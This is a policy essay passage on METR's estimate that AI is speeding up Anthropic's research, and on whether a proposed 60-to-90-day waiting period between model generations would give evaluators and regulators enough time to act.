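METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how fast AI progress is speeding up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

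METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's rate of improvement was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers, it was only 1.4 times the earlier rate. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

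Suppose that a danger depends on AI reaching a certain level of ability, and that this would have taken four years at the old pace. If progress becomes *m* times as fast and stays there, the danger is 4/*m* years away. The table compares this with two lead times, eight months for an evaluator to run its first test and the AI Office's 921 days to gain its enforcement powers:

| Pace compared with before | Time until the danger | Spare time for an evaluator | Spare time for a regulator with powers |
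|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 months | 40 months | 18 months |
| 1.3 | 37 months | 29 months | 7 months |
| 1.4 | 34 months | 26 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 16 months | 6 months late |
| 3 | 16 months | 8 months | 14 months late |

If AI progress doubles in pace, both bodies have two fewer years, but only the regulator runs out of time. Faster progress therefore makes the choice of endpoint more important, because at the old pace a government could choose the wrong one and still start soon enough. AI might also speed up some of the work of setting up these bodies, for example by helping officials check safety reports, but it won't shorten a transition period that legislators have already fixed.

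The pace may not stay constant. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A government that needed 921 days would have had to start at the end of April 2025 to finish within a year of her essay of 6 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed its analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version.

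Kapoor and colleagues doubt that results on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. METR's estimate is compatible with this doubt, since it covers only well-specified tasks. The time governments have therefore depends partly on what share of AI research consists of such tasks. If most of it does, or if companies can turn the rest into such tasks, the shorter forecasts are more likely to be right.

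The evidence may also get harder to collect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

One response to short forecasts is to slow AI progress. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for this but rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

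The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its main parts. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

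Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). During those days, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposed law has been poorly received outside the company.

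The wait would not give governments time to build a regulator. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a seventh of the time the AI Office took to get its enforcement powers. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Even if, as he assumes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level, waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

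An institution that already exists could make better use of the wait, but it would have to be fast. If a 60-day wait had begun on the day METR started work at Anthropic, it would have ended on 11 October, before METR finished. A 90-day wait would have ended on 10 November, five days after METR published. METR was studying a whole company's research, a bigger job than testing one model, but it already had trained staff and the company's cooperation. The AI Office is slower. As of 6 December, it was still assessing the replies to formal requests it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic at least 53 days earlier.

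The tests themselves need not take long, since the fastest successful attack in the British institute's hardest cyber range took just over five hours. Preparing the tests, interpreting the results and deciding what to do probably take longer. To use a wait of 60 to 90 days, an institution would need:

- evaluators who already work inside the company and have seen the model during training
- tests that are hard enough for the new model, with written criteria for failure
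- the power to extend the wait at once if the model fails, with a quick appeal for the company

It would also need to check that the company was waiting. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not which model its researchers use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists this internal use as what a regulator must observe to enforce any such delay. Evaluators inside the company could inspect usage logs and interview researchers. A regulator that relied on the company's own reports would have little chance of catching a violation within 90 days.

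If a company may use its model when the evaluation period ends unless someone objects, a slow or understaffed evaluator provides no protection. If the company needs approval first, a slow evaluator stops the company's progress, and the government will face pressure to approve the model before the tests are finished. Requiring approval is safer while the evaluator is new, but it gives foreign rivals more time to catch up. In Gan's example with a racing foreign rival, making the leading country's companies do their research with older models lowered the risk from those companies but raised the risk to the world as a whole.
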